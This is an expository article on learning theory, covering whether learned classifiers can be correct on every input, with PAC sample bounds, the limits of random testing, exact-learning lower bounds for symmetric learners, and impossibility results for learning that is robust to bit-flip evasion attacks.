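# Correctness on all inputs: what learned classifiers can guarantee when the inputs are exponentially many

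## What correctness on all inputs means

A classifier is a program that reads an input and returns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. In machine learning, a learning algorithm, or learner, produces the classifier from example inputs with their correct labels. Practitioners usually judge the classifier by how often it errs on inputs of the same kind that the learner never saw. A harder question is whether a learner can produce a classifier that is right everywhere, on every possible input, when the possible inputs vastly outnumber the examples. Computer scientists have proved both positive and negative results, which differ partly because they use different meanings of "everywhere".

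### Inputs, rules and what examples leave open

Most of the theory concerns inputs made of bits. The set of all strings of n bits, written {0,1}^n, is called the Boolean cube and has 2^n members. Practical classifiers can take such inputs too. Domingos's *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* describes a spam filter that reads one bit for each word in the dictionary, set to 1 if the word occurs in the email. With 100,000 words, the filter has 2^100,000 possible inputs, a number with about 30,000 digits.

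The target, c, is the true rule, which gives each input its correct label. The hypothesis, h, is the rule the learner outputs after training. Labelled examples narrow down which rule the target could be. When n = 3, there are 8 inputs, each of which can have either label, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Each new labelled example eliminates half of the remaining rules, so 8 rules remain after five examples. Those 8 are all the ways of labelling the three unseen inputs, and four of them label any given unseen input 1 while the other four label it 0.

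The same thing happens at any size. Of the 2^(2^n) rules on n bits, 2^(2^n − m) fit a given set of m distinct labelled examples, and these split evenly on every unseen input, so nothing follows about those inputs from the data alone. Domingos gives the example of a Boolean function of 100 variables and a million examples. The labels of 2^100 − 10^6 inputs are still unknown, and without further information no method of guessing them beats a coin flip. He traces the observation to David Hume, and its formal version to David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner beats random guessing over all possible functions.

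So the learner needs an assumption, and the standard one is that the target rule comes from a particular set of rules, called a concept class. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, describes this as a promise that the target belongs to a class the learner knows in advance. A common example is the class of monotone conjunctions, rules that output 1 exactly when every bit in some fixed set is 1. There are only 2^n of these on n bits, so for three bits there are 8, compared with 256 possible rules overall. Within this class, the label on one input can determine the label on another. If 101 has label 1, the conjunction cannot require the middle bit to be 1, so the untested input 111 must also have label 1.

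How much stronger correctness on all inputs is than approximate correctness depends on which rules are in the class, not just on how many. A parity rule outputs 1 when an odd number of the bits in some fixed set are 1. Two different parity rules disagree on exactly half the inputs, so if the target is a parity rule and the learner outputs one that errs on less than half the inputs, it errs on none. There are 2^n parity rules, and there are also 2^n rules that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others, but any two of the latter differ on only two inputs. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, pointed out that without typical positive examples to start from, finding such a single-input target takes an exponential search or a more powerful source of answers.

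### What a modest sample guarantees

Valiant's paper founded the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, and its central idea was to require only an approximation of the target. The learner must run in polynomial time and, with high probability, output a rule h that is close to the target c. Closeness is measured by average error, which is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x) when x is drawn from a distribution D over inputs. The training examples are also drawn from D, so, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains, the distribution determines which inputs matter.

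The guarantee has two parameters, an error level ε and a failure probability δ. Given enough random examples, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis whose average error is at most ε. In the distribution-free version, this must hold for every target in the class and every distribution D.

For a finite set H of candidate rules the proof takes a few lines, and Domingos gives it. Call a rule bad if its average error exceeds ε. A given bad rule agrees with m independent random examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives all m examples is below |H|(1 − ε)^m. A learner that always outputs a rule consistent with its examples is therefore safe, up to probability δ, once

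m ≥ (1/ε) (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)).

The bound depends on the size of H only through its logarithm. For monotone conjunctions on 100 bits, ln |H| is about 69, and with ε and δ both at 1%, about 7,400 examples suffice. A simple procedure finds a consistent conjunction. It starts by requiring all 100 bits to be 1, then drops any bit that is 0 in some example with label 1. The result can err only by outputting 0 where the target outputs 1, which is the one-sided error in Valiant's definition.

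Infinite classes behave in much the same way. Linear classifiers, for example, compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) recalls that the number of training examples they need grows roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions, regardless of how many possible inputs there are or what distribution they come from. The paper explains that an input too rare to appear in the training set will probably not appear in the test either, so failing to learn it adds almost nothing to the average error. This argument gives no reason to expect the right label on the rare input itself.

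Domingos warns that such bounds are very loose. For decision trees of up to 10 levels on 100 Boolean features, the same formula requires half a million examples to reach the 1% levels, but a small fraction of that is enough in practice. If H is the set of all rules on the cube, however, ln |H| is proportional to 2^n, so the formula requires exponentially many examples, as expected from the counting argument.

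### A hundred bits

At n = 100 the cube has about 1.27 × 10^30 members. A machine that tested a billion of them every second would need about 4 × 10^13 years, around three thousand times the age of the universe. At n = 60 the same machine would finish in about 37 years, and each further bit doubles the time, so exhaustive testing becomes impractical at around 60 bits. Domingos estimates that a training set of a trillion examples covers a fraction of about 10^−18 of the 100-bit cube.

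Now suppose the hypothesis has an average error of 2^−40 under the uniform distribution, in which every input is equally likely. That is less than one error in a trillion, but it still leaves 2^100 × 2^−40 = 2^60 wrong inputs, more than a billion billion. A user who sends random inputs will almost certainly never encounter one of these, but an opponent can search for them deliberately.

Random testing cannot close a gap of this kind. If the error rate is p, the chance of N clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report complication rates of zero. If none of n patients has had the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. After a billion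 clean tests, a tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 × 10^−9. On the 100-bit cube with uniform inputs, that still allows nearly 4 × 10^21 wrong answers. Pushing the limit below 2^−100, the smallest nonzero error rate, would take about 3 × 2^100 random tests, three times as many as trying every input once.

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a required failure probability of 10^−9 over a ten-hour mission. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in that time. If each input independently causes a failure with probability p, the mission fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^360,000, so p can be at most about 2.8 × 10^−15.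 At that rate, a single test machine would run for about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before one failure, and ten thousand machines would need 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that someone must also decide whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

Language models answer far more queries after release than before it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a test can therefore miss failures even when test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. An error rate of 3 × 10^−9, just at the limit that a billion error-free tests allow, would produce about 300 errors in a hundred billion queries. *PosteriorBench* (2026) addresses the same difficulty and calls for algorithms that steer sampling towards the rare behaviour, because drawing enough ordinary transcripts becomes impractical. *Controlling the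 Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) assumes that testers may not observe every kind of failure and bounds the "missing mass", the total probability of what has not yet appeared. The bound stays valid however often the testers look at the running total. These results are useful before a release, but they concern probabilities under a distribution, and a single wrong input can have an arbitrarily small probability.

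### Three demands that go beyond average error

People who want more than a low average error want at least three different things, and proving that one is impossible does not necessarily rule out the others.

Exact learning is the task of producing a hypothesis h such that h(x) = c(x) for every x in the cube. György and colleagues want to make it a goal of AI research. They have deductive reasoning in mind, where one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion, and their examples include applying tax law and calculating insurance payouts from the rules of a policy. They also argue that the developer of a general-purpose system does not know the distribution of the inputs its users will send, and so has no particular average to minimise. To be safe, the developer must do well under all distributions. This is equivalent to exactness, because if the hypothesis is wrong on any input, one of those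 distributions puts all its weight on that input.

Security researchers tend to ask for a more local guarantee, correctness on every input near a typical one. A spammer, for example, starts from a message the filter would have caught and changes a few words until it passes. This is an evasion attack, and the altered input is an adversarial example. On the cube, the natural measure of nearness is Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two inputs differ. The Hamming ball of radius ρ around x contains every input within distance ρ of x. The radius is the adversary's perturbation budget, the largest number of bits it may flip. Balls are tiny compared with the cube, but they grow fast with the radius. On 100 bits, a ball of radius 1 has 101 members, a ball of radius 5 has about 79 million, and a ball of radius 10 has about 1.9 × 10^13. Checking a ball of radius 10 would take the billion-a-second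 machine more than five hours for each typical input.

The robust error of a hypothesis is the probability that an input x from D has a point in its ball where the adversary wins. There are two common ways of deciding when the adversary has won, and Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, set them side by side:

- Exact in the ball: the adversary wins if some z within distance ρ of x has h(z) ≠ c(z).
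- Constant in the ball: the adversary wins if some z within distance ρ of x has h(z) ≠ c(x).

The exact-in-the-ball definition requires the hypothesis to match the target throughout the ball, while the constant-in-the-ball definition requires it to keep the centre's correct label throughout the ball, even where the target's label differs. When ρ = 0, both reduce to average error. When ρ = n, the ball is the whole cube, so the exact-in-the-ball definition requires the hypothesis to be correct on every input, and the constant-in-the-ball definition can be satisfied only if the target gives every input of positive probability the same label.

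The constant version is popular because anyone can evaluate it from the hypothesis and the label of x. The exact version requires the target's labels at points outside the training set, which the learner may have no way of getting. For many problems the choice makes no difference. The two definitions coincide when the correct label does not change within the ball, a condition that *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) calls "truth proximity". Images are the standard case, since a photograph still shows the same thing after a change too slight for a person to notice.

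Parity is the standard case where truth proximity fails. Let the target be the parity of some non-empty set of bits, and let the hypothesis equal the target, so it is correct on every input. Flipping one bit of the set in any input x changes both the correct label and the hypothesis's answer. The constant definition counts the changed answer as a win for the adversary. If the adversary can flip one bit, the hypothesis therefore has robust error 1 under the constant definition, but 0 under the exact definition.

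It gets odder if one compares the true rule with a useless one. A hypothesis that answers 0 to everything has robust error 1/2 under the constant definition and uniform inputs, since the adversary wins only where the centre's label is 1. The useless rule thus beats the true one. Under the exact definition its robust error is 1, because every input either has label 1 or is one flip away from an input that does. Nor is parity a hard class that one might excuse for behaving badly. Gourdeau and colleagues note that n membership queries, requests for the correct label of an input the learner chooses, are enough to learn it exactly. (For plain parity, ask about the n strings that contain a single 1; the answers spell out the set.)

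Diochnos and colleagues also describe a third definition in use, under which the adversary wins if the prediction changes at all, so that h(z) ≠ h(x). This definition doesn't refer to the target, and a constant hypothesis is perfectly robust under it. Both groups settle on the exact-in-the-ball definition as the one that guarantees an actual mistake, and the plain term "robust error" refers to that definition.

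The last demand concerns how bad an error is. Paul Christiano, in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. For a classifier, the demand is that some possible errors be marked as catastrophic and that the hypothesis make none of these on any input, though it may make others. People ask for this in high-stakes deployment, where a low failure rate is not enough if a single failure is unacceptable. A hypothesis can meet the demand with 2^60 harmless errors or fail it with a single catastrophic one. That error may occur on an input many bit flips away from any typical input, where a robust error of zero guarantees nothing.

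## The view that examples cannot settle every input

The number of examples that guarantees a low average error grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, but György and colleagues prove that even a small concept class can be hard to learn exactly. Two candidate rules are enough to make any learner that depends on random examples fail, and the two can be as simple as "greater than" and "greater than or equal to". They conclude that developers who train and test a system on samples should not expect it to be right on every input, however high it scores.

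### Two rules that a single input separates

Suppose the target is one of two rules on n bits. The first outputs 0 on every input, and the second outputs 1 on the string of n zeros and 0 everywhere else. The learner is given both rules and m labelled examples from the uniform distribution. It can identify the target only if the all-zero string is among the examples, which happens with probability at most m/2^n. With 100 bits and a billion examples, this bound is about 8 × 10^−22.

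If the string does not appear among the examples, every example has label 0 under both rules. The learner then sees the same data in both cases and must give the same answer, which is wrong for one of the rules. To succeed reliably whichever rule is the target, it needs on the order of 2^n examples, about the number of strings in the cube.

For average error the same problem is trivial. The two rules differ on one input, so a learner that ignores its data and returns either of them has an average error of at most 2^−n. Both rules are linear classifiers, and György and colleagues note that even for the class of all linear classifiers, roughly n² examples are enough to bring the average error below 1/n with high probability. For 100-bit inputs, that means about 10,000 examples for an error of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 10^30 to learn the rule exactly.

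They also argue that exact learning fails even from the uniform distribution, which gives every input a positive probability. Training data that did not cover the relevant kind of input therefore cannot explain every failure of a trained system, though developers usually blame it.

The general lower bound applies to any concept class and any distribution. Let p be the smallest probability with which two different rules in the class disagree on a random input. With fewer than 1/(2p) examples, every learner has some target in the class that it fails to return with probability at least 1/4.

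The proof considers two rules, h and h′, that disagree with probability p. All m examples miss the region of disagreement with probability (1 − p)^m. When that happens, h and h′ give the sample identical labels, so the learner's output is the same for both rules and cannot equal both. The learner's probabilities of failing on h and on h′ therefore add up to at least (1 − p)^m, which is at least 1 − mp. If m is at most 1/(2p), the sum is at least 1/2, so one of the two probabilities must be at least 1/4. The argument applies to any learner, regardless of its computing power.

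The bound is also nearly tight. Every wrong rule in the class has an average error of at least p, so enough examples to guarantee a consistent learner an error below p will also eliminate all the wrong rules. The difficulty therefore depends mainly on how close the two nearest rules are, and much less on the number of rules. For parity rules on 100 bits, p is 1/2, and 107 random examples identify the right rule with 99% probability. There are just as many monotone conjunctions, but the conjunction of all 100 bits and the conjunction of the first 99 disagree on only one input, so learning that class exactly takes at least 2^99 uniformly random examples.

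### "Greater" and "greater or equal"

One objection to the all-zero example is that the learner sees only one label until it has seen almost every input. György and colleagues answer it with a task in which both labels are common. Each 100-bit input represents two 50-bit numbers, LEFT and RIGHT. One rule outputs 1 when LEFT ≥ RIGHT, and the other outputs 1 when LEFT > RIGHT.

Both rules are linear. If the bits of LEFT have weights 2^49, 2^48, down to 1, and the bits of RIGHT have the same weights with a minus sign, the weighted sum is LEFT − RIGHT. The first rule outputs 1 when the sum is at least 0, and the second when it is at least 1.

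The rules "greater or equal" and "greater" disagree only on ties. With two 2-bit numbers there are 16 inputs, four of which are ties (0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111), so "greater or equal" outputs 1 on ten inputs and "greater" on six. With two 50-bit numbers, 2^50 of the 2^100 inputs are ties, a fraction of 2^−50, or about 9 × 10^−16, and each rule outputs 1 on almost exactly half the inputs. A billion random examples have about a one-in-a-million chance of including a tie. If they include no tie, a learner that has worked out everything else about the task can only guess between the two rules.

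The general bound implies that at least 2^49 examples are necessary, or about 5.6 × 10^14. A machine that generated a billion examples a second would produce that many in six and a half days, so the requirement is not an absolute obstacle at this size. For two 64-bit numbers, an ordinary size for integers in a computer, the same machine would need 292 years to reach the corresponding bound.

A learner that picks the wrong rule errs on about 10^15 inputs, all of one easily described kind. They may be common in use, whatever their share of all possible inputs. For example, a program that checks whether a payment covers a bill will often process ties, where the payment exactly equals the bill.

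Something very close to this has happened in a real network. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to add and subtract. When the two numbers in a subtraction were identical, their first model output −000000 instead of +000000. The sign should be plus if the first number is greater than or equal to the second, but on ties the model behaved as if the rule were "greater than". Identical pairs made up 0.0001% of random six-digit questions, and a training run used between one and four million questions, so it would have included a handful of such pairs at most.

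Quirke and colleagues raised the share of identical pairs to 0.6% and also made other rare cases more frequent. Of their 46 models, 29 then got fewer than ten answers wrong in a million test questions, but most of the models trained only on subtraction got ten or more wrong.

### From some target to a given target

The general bound shows that each learner fails on some target in the class, but that target may not be the one that matters. A learner that returns "greater or equal" whatever the data is useless in general but perfect when that is the target. György and colleagues concede that, in practice, one learner that succeeds at one task is enough. Their second theorem therefore concerns a given target and applies to symmetric learners.

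A learner is symmetric under a transformation if transforming the training data transforms the learned rule in the same way and changes nothing else. Three cases matter here:

- Label symmetry: if every 0 and 1 among the training labels changes places, so do all the learner's predictions.
- Variable symmetry: if the positions of the input bits are shuffled in the same way throughout, the learner returns the same rule with its positions shuffled.
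- Token symmetry: if two symbols of the input alphabet are exchanged throughout, the learner returns the same rule with those symbols exchanged.

Now let G be a group of transformations under which both the learner and the input distribution are symmetric, let h be the target, and write gh for the rule that a transformation g turns h into. Let p be the smallest probability that h and gh disagree on a random input, over all g that change h at all. With fewer than 1/(2p) examples, the learner fails to return h itself with probability at least 1/4. (The paper's own statement leaves out only the identity transformation. The minimum also has to leave out any other g that maps h to itself, or the bound would be infinite for a constant rule.)

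The proof takes the set of all rules gh as the concept class. By the general bound, the learner fails on at least one of these rules with probability at least 1/4. By symmetry, it fails on all of them with equal probability, so it fails on h with probability at least 1/4.

Multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit of a layer is connected to every unit of the next, have variable symmetry under the usual training methods. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, explain why. If the initial first-layer weights are drawn independently from one distribution, no input position starts out different from any other. Plain gradient descent and adaptive methods such as Adam preserve this symmetry at each update. The networks also have label symmetry if the initial weights of the last layer are as likely to be positive as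 negative.

According to György and colleagues, a transformer trained by gradient descent has token symmetry, and has label symmetry on two-label tasks, but lacks variable symmetry. Whether a transformer has variable symmetry depends on its design, however. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) analyses transformers that mark positions with independent random vectors and let each position attend to all the others, and these treat all orderings of the input alike.

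In the comparison task, multilayer perceptrons and transformers each have a symmetry that turns "greater or equal" into "greater". A multilayer perceptron is symmetric under exchanging LEFT and RIGHT and flipping every label. A transformer is symmetric under exchanging 0 and 1 throughout the input and flipping every label, which has the same effect because replacing every bit by its opposite reverses the order of the numbers. The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2^−50, so both kinds of network need at least 2^49 uniform examples to learn "greater or equal" reliably.

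Symmetry also increases the number of examples a learner needs when the goal is low average error, but by much less. Li and colleagues construct a task on d-dimensional inputs that a convolutional network, whose design suits images, can learn from a fixed number of examples, while a fully connected network trained by most standard methods needs on the order of d². *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2023) uses the same step as the proof above, bounding the number of examples a symmetric learner needs by the number any learner would need for the class enlarged by the symmetries. In these results the increase is polynomial in the input size, whereas for exact learning it can be exponential.

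### When the information is there

The theorems concern samples that lack the deciding example. György and colleagues also ran two simulations, which suggest that a common training method can be slow, or need exponentially many examples, even when the data are much better than uniform draws. Both simulations use the comparison task and the maximum-margin classifier, the linear rule whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. Gradient descent with the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, approaches this classifier in the long run when a linear rule fits the data.

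The first simulation used small, ideal training sets. The paper proves that for any linear target on n bits, some set of at most 2n + 2 examples makes the maximum-margin classifier equal to the target. For two 50-bit numbers, that is at most 202 examples. The simulation used sets of this kind, with a size proportional to the length of the numbers, and followed gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps so that step size could not affect the outcome. Training did produce a classifier that was correct on every input, but so slowly that the plot needs an exponential time axis.

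Learning is slow partly because an example's influence on the weights fades exponentially once the classifier gets it right by a clear margin, and partly because the target is an awkward rule for a linear classifier. To be correct on every pair, the classifier must give each bit of LEFT more weight than all the lower bits of LEFT together, so with 50-bit numbers the leading bit gets more than 2^48 times the weight of the last. A program that reads both numbers from the left and stops at the first difference needs no such weights. The slowness therefore comes partly from using a linear rule and this loss, and György and colleagues mention that more aggressive step sizes might help.

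The second simulation computes the maximum-margin classifier directly instead of using gradient descent. It draws examples at random from the support vectors, the inputs nearest the boundary. In this task, those are pairs of numbers that are equal or differ by one in the direction that changes the label. About half the sample is therefore ties, which uniform sampling almost never produces. The number of examples needed to classify every input correctly still grows exponentially with the length of the numbers.

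Two equal numbers have the same leading bit, and so do two consecutive numbers, except for the pair 0111…1 and 1000…0. Until the sample includes that pair, the classifier has no evidence that it should count the leading bit of LEFT in favour of a 1 and the leading bit of RIGHT against it. For 50-bit numbers, that pair is one of 2^51 − 1 support vectors.

György and colleagues cite an experiment by Guy Van den Broeck (2023) with a transformer whose initial weights solved a logical reasoning problem exactly. Further training by next-token prediction on instances of the same problem could destroy that exact solution.

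### How much depends on random sampling

All these lower bounds assume that the learner receives randomly drawn examples. A learner that can make membership queries can ask for the label of one tie, which settles the choice between "greater" and "greater or equal". A developer who knows which inputs are difficult can get much the same effect by changing the training distribution.

The training distribution has to be changed in the right way, though. Suppose that 20% of the training pairs are ties and the rest are uniform. A few dozen examples are then enough to distinguish "greater or equal" from "greater". But a multilayer perceptron also has to learn which positions count for more, and evidence about the last two positions is rare. Swapping those two positions in both numbers leaves this distribution unchanged, and it changes the target only on pairs whose first 48 bits match and whose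 last two bits are 01 in one number and 10 in the other. Such pairs make up a fraction 2^−51 of uniform pairs. By the theorem on symmetric learners, the network still needs more than 10^15 examples.

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers to compare four-digit numbers and used a sampling scheme that avoids this problem. Uniform sampling gives one tie in 9,000 pairs. They instead divided the training pairs into five equally frequent groups, in which the first 0, 1, 2, 3 or all 4 digits are guaranteed to match. A fifth of the pairs are therefore ties, and near-ties of every degree are common. The same scheme for 50-bit numbers would have 51 groups. At least one pair in 51 would be a tie, and at least one in 408 would reveal the order of the last two positions, so the number of examples needed to learn these two distinctions would no longer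 grow exponentially with the length of the numbers.

Long carries are the rare hard cases in addition, as near-ties are in comparison. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) describes a network that added more than 99% of random long numbers with no wrong digits, but typically failed when a carry had to pass through more than about 20 binary places. Random tests almost never contain such a carry. Adding hard training examples helped only up to the carry length they contained. The network then usually got 20-step carries right, but not 30-step ones. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports better results from training on sums generated by first choosing a carry length uniformly at random, then choosing a random sum that contains a carry of that length. Transformers trained this way could add numbers longer than any in their training set, even with long carries.

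A learner's built-in preferences matter just as much, since the theorem on symmetric learners does not cover a learner whose preferences suit the target. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) tested addition models on sums in which a carry runs through 20 digits, which never occurred in their training. Models that wrote the answer from the last digit to the first stayed nearly perfect, while those that used the usual order fell to 80% accuracy. Writing the last digit first lets each digit depend only on the digits in its column and one carry, which makes the correct rule easier to express.

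The examples can also contain more than an input and its label. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks on recordings of a procedure at work, which show what it reads, writes and does next at each step but not its internal state. For binary addition they used 25 recordings, with numbers of at most three digits. They extracted discrete programs from the trained networks and proved that these programs add correctly at every length. The proof for the networks themselves needs further assumptions, which they checked by experiment. The design helps a great deal here, because the network applies the same small set of steps at every digit, and two different procedures of that kind tend to differ on short inputs. But Papazov and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no method can learn every procedure of this type from a polynomial number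 of recordings of polynomial length.

So the bounds do not rule out exactness on a task whose rule the developer already understands. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that networks designed for graphs can learn certain graph algorithms exactly, though in the idealised limit of infinitely wide networks and with a cap on how many connections each node may have. The bounds do show that a near-perfect score on random inputs is not enough to conclude that the system has learned the rule, an inference developers are often tempted to make. If the learner could just as easily have learned another rule that agrees with the right one on almost all inputs, the score is equally good evidence for both.

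György and colleagues make a stronger claim about general-purpose systems. They argue that such a system must handle the variety of natural language, so its designers cannot build in a preference for each rule it will have to follow. It will therefore need many symmetries, and more examples to learn from as a result. This is plausible, but it goes beyond the theorem. A transformer is symmetric between the tokens 0 and 1 when its weights are random. Training on a large body of text breaks that symmetry, so the bound for "greater or equal" no longer applies to anything the transformer learns next. Experiments would have to test whether the preferences it acquired in training favour the right rule.

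The evidence for this view is mixed. Zhao and colleagues took 50 word problems about adding several quantities and lengthened each by one to six clauses of the same form, such as another group of customers who each buy some DVDs. All ten open-source language models they tested became less accurate as the problems got longer, often because they left out a term or counted one twice. The models may have learned a rule that matches addition only for sums of familiar length. Or they may have learned the right rule but skip or repeat terms when the list is long. Zhao and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is correct.

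## The view that a few changed bits are enough

Someone who deploys a classifier may need it to be correct only on typical inputs and everything within a few bit flips of them, rather than on the whole cube. A spammer, for example, can change a message only so much before it stops working as an advertisement. This requirement, low robust error, seems only slightly stronger than low average error, which can be achieved with relatively few ordinary samples.

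Gourdeau and colleagues at Oxford proved that for almost every concept class, random examples cannot give a distribution-free guarantee of low robust error, even against an adversary who flips a single bit. Diochnos and colleagues at the University of Virginia proved that on uniform inputs, an adversary who flips about 1.17√n bits can raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50%. Both limits come from information or geometry, so more computing power does not help the learner.

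### Two bits that always agree

In the simplest case, one rule outputs the first bit of the input and another outputs the second. The first two bits always agree in the data, and all the other bits are fair coin tosses. For a spam filter, the first two bits could represent two words that only ever occur together. The two rules therefore agree on every example, and a learner that returns either one has an average error of zero.

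Now the adversary flips the first bit of an input. The two rules label the altered input differently, so any hypothesis disagrees with one of them there. This holds for every input in the data, so the hypothesis's robust errors with each rule as the target add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 1/2. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so it cannot tell which rule is the target.

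The step generalises. Write R(a, b) for the probability that a random input has a point within the perturbation budget on which rules a and b disagree. For any two rules c₁ and c₂ and any hypothesis h,

R(c₁, c₂) ≤ R(h, c₁) + R(h, c₂),

because wherever c₁ and c₂ disagree, h disagrees with one of them. To defeat every learner, it is enough to find two rules that look the same on the sample but that the adversary can separate.

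The examples that distinguish "greater" from "greater or equal" were rare, but a learner with enough data would eventually see one. Here the distinguishing inputs have probability zero, so even with unlimited data the learner can only guess which rule is correct.

Gourdeau and colleagues extended the argument to every nontrivial class. They call a class trivial if it contains at most two rules and these disagree on every input, so a single example identifies the target. For any other class, no learner can guarantee low robust error from polynomially many random examples under every distribution, even with a budget of one flip.

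The proof starts with two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another. If we turn the first input into the second by flipping one bit at a time, some flip leads from agreement to disagreement. Let z be the input just before that flip. The proof then uses a distribution concentrated around z, in which each bit that either rule depends on matches the corresponding bit of z with probability 1 − η, for a tiny η, and the other bits are fair coin tosses.

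Suppose that 100 bits matter and η is 10^−12. The chance that any of a million examples differs from z in a bit that matters is at most 10^6 × 100 × 10^−12, or one in ten thousand. The learner will almost certainly see only examples that the two rules label the same way. But nearly every new input also matches z in those bits, so it is one bit flip away from an input on which the rules disagree. For one of the two target rules, the learner's expected robust error is therefore about 1/2 or more. Every input has a positive probability under this distribution, so the theorem does not depend on inputs that never occur. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, adds that the impossibility also holds for infinite samples if the distribution may give some inputs probability zero.

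Gourdeau concedes that the distribution is unnatural, and suggests that it may be unfair to demand good performance when two copies of the same feature differ, since such an input may not be a meaningful instance of the problem. That is reasonable if the two bits record the same measurement, but less convincing for the two words in the spam example, because a spammer can delete one of them and the filter still has to classify the email.

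What a learner can guarantee also depends on how robust error is defined. Montasser and colleagues obtained distribution-free guarantees in 2019 under the constant-in-the-ball definition. Gourdeau explains that a learner using this definition can give every point in a ball the label of its centre, so each example supplies a whole ball of labelled points. Under the exact definition, those labels would be wrong wherever the target's label differs from the centre's, and random examples do not show the learner where that happens.

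### Thirty flips in a thousand bits

Uniformly random inputs are not contrived to make learning hard, and monotone conjunctions are among the simplest rules. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 bits. Rule A outputs 1 when bits 1 to 60 are all 1, and rule B outputs 1 when bits 61 to 120 are all 1. A random input satisfies each rule with probability 2^−60, or about 9 × 10^−19. In a billion random examples, the chance that even one has label 1 under either rule is less than two in a billion. The labels are therefore almost certainly all 0, which gives the learner almost no information about which rule is the target.

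An adversary with 30 flips can usually make the two rules disagree. A random input has, on average, 30 ones among the 60 bits of rule B. About 55% of inputs have at least 30, and for these the adversary can set the remaining bits to 1 with its 30 flips. Rule B then outputs 1, while rule A, whose bits the adversary has not touched, almost certainly still outputs 0. The adversary can also target rule A's bits instead, and at least one of the two attacks succeeds for about 80% of inputs. By the inequality above, every hypothesis has a robust error of at least 40% for one of the two targets.

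The usual procedure for learning conjunctions does somewhat worse than that. If it sees no example with label 1, it drops no bits and returns the conjunction of all 1,000. If rule A is the target, this hypothesis has an average error of less than 10^−18 and a robust error of 55%.

The same construction works against an adversary with any budget of ρ flips, using two conjunctions of 2ρ bits each with no bit in common. With fewer than roughly 0.35 × 4^ρ examples, there is at least an even chance that both conjunctions label every example in the sample 0. That threshold is about 360,000 examples for 10 flips, 4 × 10^11 for 20 and 4 × 10^17 for 30. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general lower bound in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, showing that the number of examples must grow exponentially with the budget for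 monotone conjunctions and every class that contains them.

The logarithm appears because 4^ρ is a fixed power of n when the budget ρ is a constant multiple of log n. If the budget grows faster than log n, 4^ρ eventually exceeds every polynomial in n, and no learner can succeed with polynomially many examples.

Gourdeau and colleagues proved that the usual procedure succeeds when the adversary can flip only a logarithmic number of bits. If the target is short, examples with label 1 turn up often enough for the procedure to find it exactly. For a target of 10 bits out of 1,000, about one random example in a thousand has label 1, and roughly 24,000 examples are enough to identify the target with 99% probability. If the target is long, the adversary can rarely make it output 1. With 10 flips, an adversary can do so for a conjunction of 60 bits on fewer than one random input in ten million. The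 learner may return the wrong conjunction, but for nearly every random input, that conjunction and the target both output 0 on every input the adversary can reach.

A polynomial number of examples can still be very large. With 1,000-bit inputs, flipping up to 10 bits can make a 34-bit conjunction output 1 on slightly more than 1% of inputs. A learner that must bring its robust error below 1% therefore has to learn something about such a target, and identifying it takes about 4 × 10^11 examples by the formula in the proof.

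An experiment by Diochnos and colleagues illustrates the two regimes on 100-bit inputs. They ran the usual procedure 500 times for each target length, with about 7,200 uniform examples in each run. It always found the exact target when the target had at most 8 bits. For targets of 14 to 99 bits, the average error was below 10^−4 but not zero, so there were still misclassified inputs that the adversary could target.

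The positive result holds for uniform data and, more generally, for log-Lipschitz distributions, under which flipping one bit of an input changes its probability by at most a constant factor. These distributions allow some correlation between bits, but they exclude the earlier example, where flipping one of two matching bits turned a common input into an impossible one.

Some classes have no such threshold because ordinary samples already determine their rules exactly. Parity is one such class, and majority is another. A majority rule outputs 1 when more than half the bits in some fixed set of odd size are 1. Gourdeau shows how to find the set by counting how often each bit agrees with the label. On 1,000 uniform bits, a bit outside the set agrees half the time, while a bit inside it agrees at least 51.2% of the time. About 150,000 examples are enough to tell which bits are in the set. The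 hypothesis is then correct on every input, so it doesn't matter how many bits the adversary can change.

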